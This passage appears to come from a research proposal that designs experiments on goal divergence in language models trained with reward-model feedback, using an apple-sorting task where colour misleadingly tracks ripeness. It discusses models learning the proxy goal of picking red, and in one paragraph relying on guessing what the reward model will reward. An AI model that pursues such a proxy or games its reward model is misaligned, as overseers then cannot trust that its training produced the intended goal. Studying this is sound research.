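| Short, frequent | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 8 minutes |
| Long, frequent | 10,000 | 50 | 500,000 | 83 minutes |
| Short, rare | 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 | 83 minutes |
| Long, rare | 10,000 | 500 | 5 million | 14 hours |

Running each combination at full speed and at a tenth of that speed gives eight conditions. In the mouse experiments, the number of steps rose with the time between rewards, but here steps and time can vary separately. Slow runs with short attempts and frequent refreshes take 83 minutes per refresh, as long as fast runs with long attempts, but process a tenth as many serial tokens in that time.

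After training, each model chooses between a red unripe apple and a green ripe one in 1,000 new cases. The researchers measure goal divergence by how often it picks the red one. In other cases, both apples have the same colour, to test whether the model can recognize ripeness at all. Each model should face every case about 30 times, so that the researchers can tell a steady preference for red from inconsistent choices. All models should have the same limit on reasoning during the test, because otherwise a difference might come from how long they think during the test instead of how they were trained.

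The candidate measures predict different patterns at full speed:

| What increases divergence | Short, frequent | Long, frequent | Short, rare | Long, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tokens per attempt | Low | High | Low | High |
| More serial tokens per refresh | Lowest | Middle | Middle | Highest |
| More updates per refresh | Low | Low | High | High |
| Fewer bits per refresh | High | High | Low | Low |

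The first two rows both correspond to reasoning steps per feedback event, but one counts each score from the reward model as feedback and the other counts only new verdicts. The third row corresponds to inner updates per feedback event, with the refreshes as the outer process and the language model's training as the inner one. The last row corresponds to information per feedback event. The third and last rows give opposite predictions because, when refreshes are rarer, each one follows more updates but also brings more verdicts. If the correction grows in exact proportion to the interval, the two effects cancel and all four combinations are equal.

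At full speed, calendar time predicts the same order as serial tokens per refresh, but it also predicts greater divergence in the slow runs. If the software waits for every attempt before each update and uses the same random numbers, a slow run performs the same operations as a fast one. It should therefore end with the same parameters, and any difference would point to a fault in the set-up. Speed could matter if people gave the verdicts at fixed time intervals, because a model that ran twice as fast would then make twice as many updates before each refresh.

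Longer attempts also give the model more time to think about the apples, which could change the result. In an additional condition, the model would write 1,000 tokens about the apples and 9,000 tokens of unrelated arithmetic. If divergence rises only when all 10,000 tokens concern the apples, serial length alone is not the cause. The researchers would also need to choose which attempts to judge so that the average information per verdict is the same in every condition.

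Distinguishing the rival explanations would require two further comparisons. To test the effect of variety, the researchers would spread the same number of attempts and verdicts over 20 kinds of sorting game instead of one. The framework of van der Weij and colleagues predicts that the model would then rely more on general strategies, such as guessing what the reward model will reward. Colour might lose its influence at the same time, so the test would also need cases where the reward model's known preferences conflict with the instructions.

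To test the effect of the reward's content, they would increase from 5% to 20% the share of training cases in which colour misleads, again with 16,000 verdicts. If this sharply reduces the preference for red while the four combinations above barely differ, the content of the reward would predict goal divergence better than the number of steps between rewards.

With 16 runs per combination and a spread of 10 percentage points between runs, the difference between all the short-attempt runs and all the long-attempt runs would have a standard error of

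10 × √(1/32 + 1/32) = 2.5 points

This is precise enough to detect a difference of 10 points reliably, but not one of 2 or 3.
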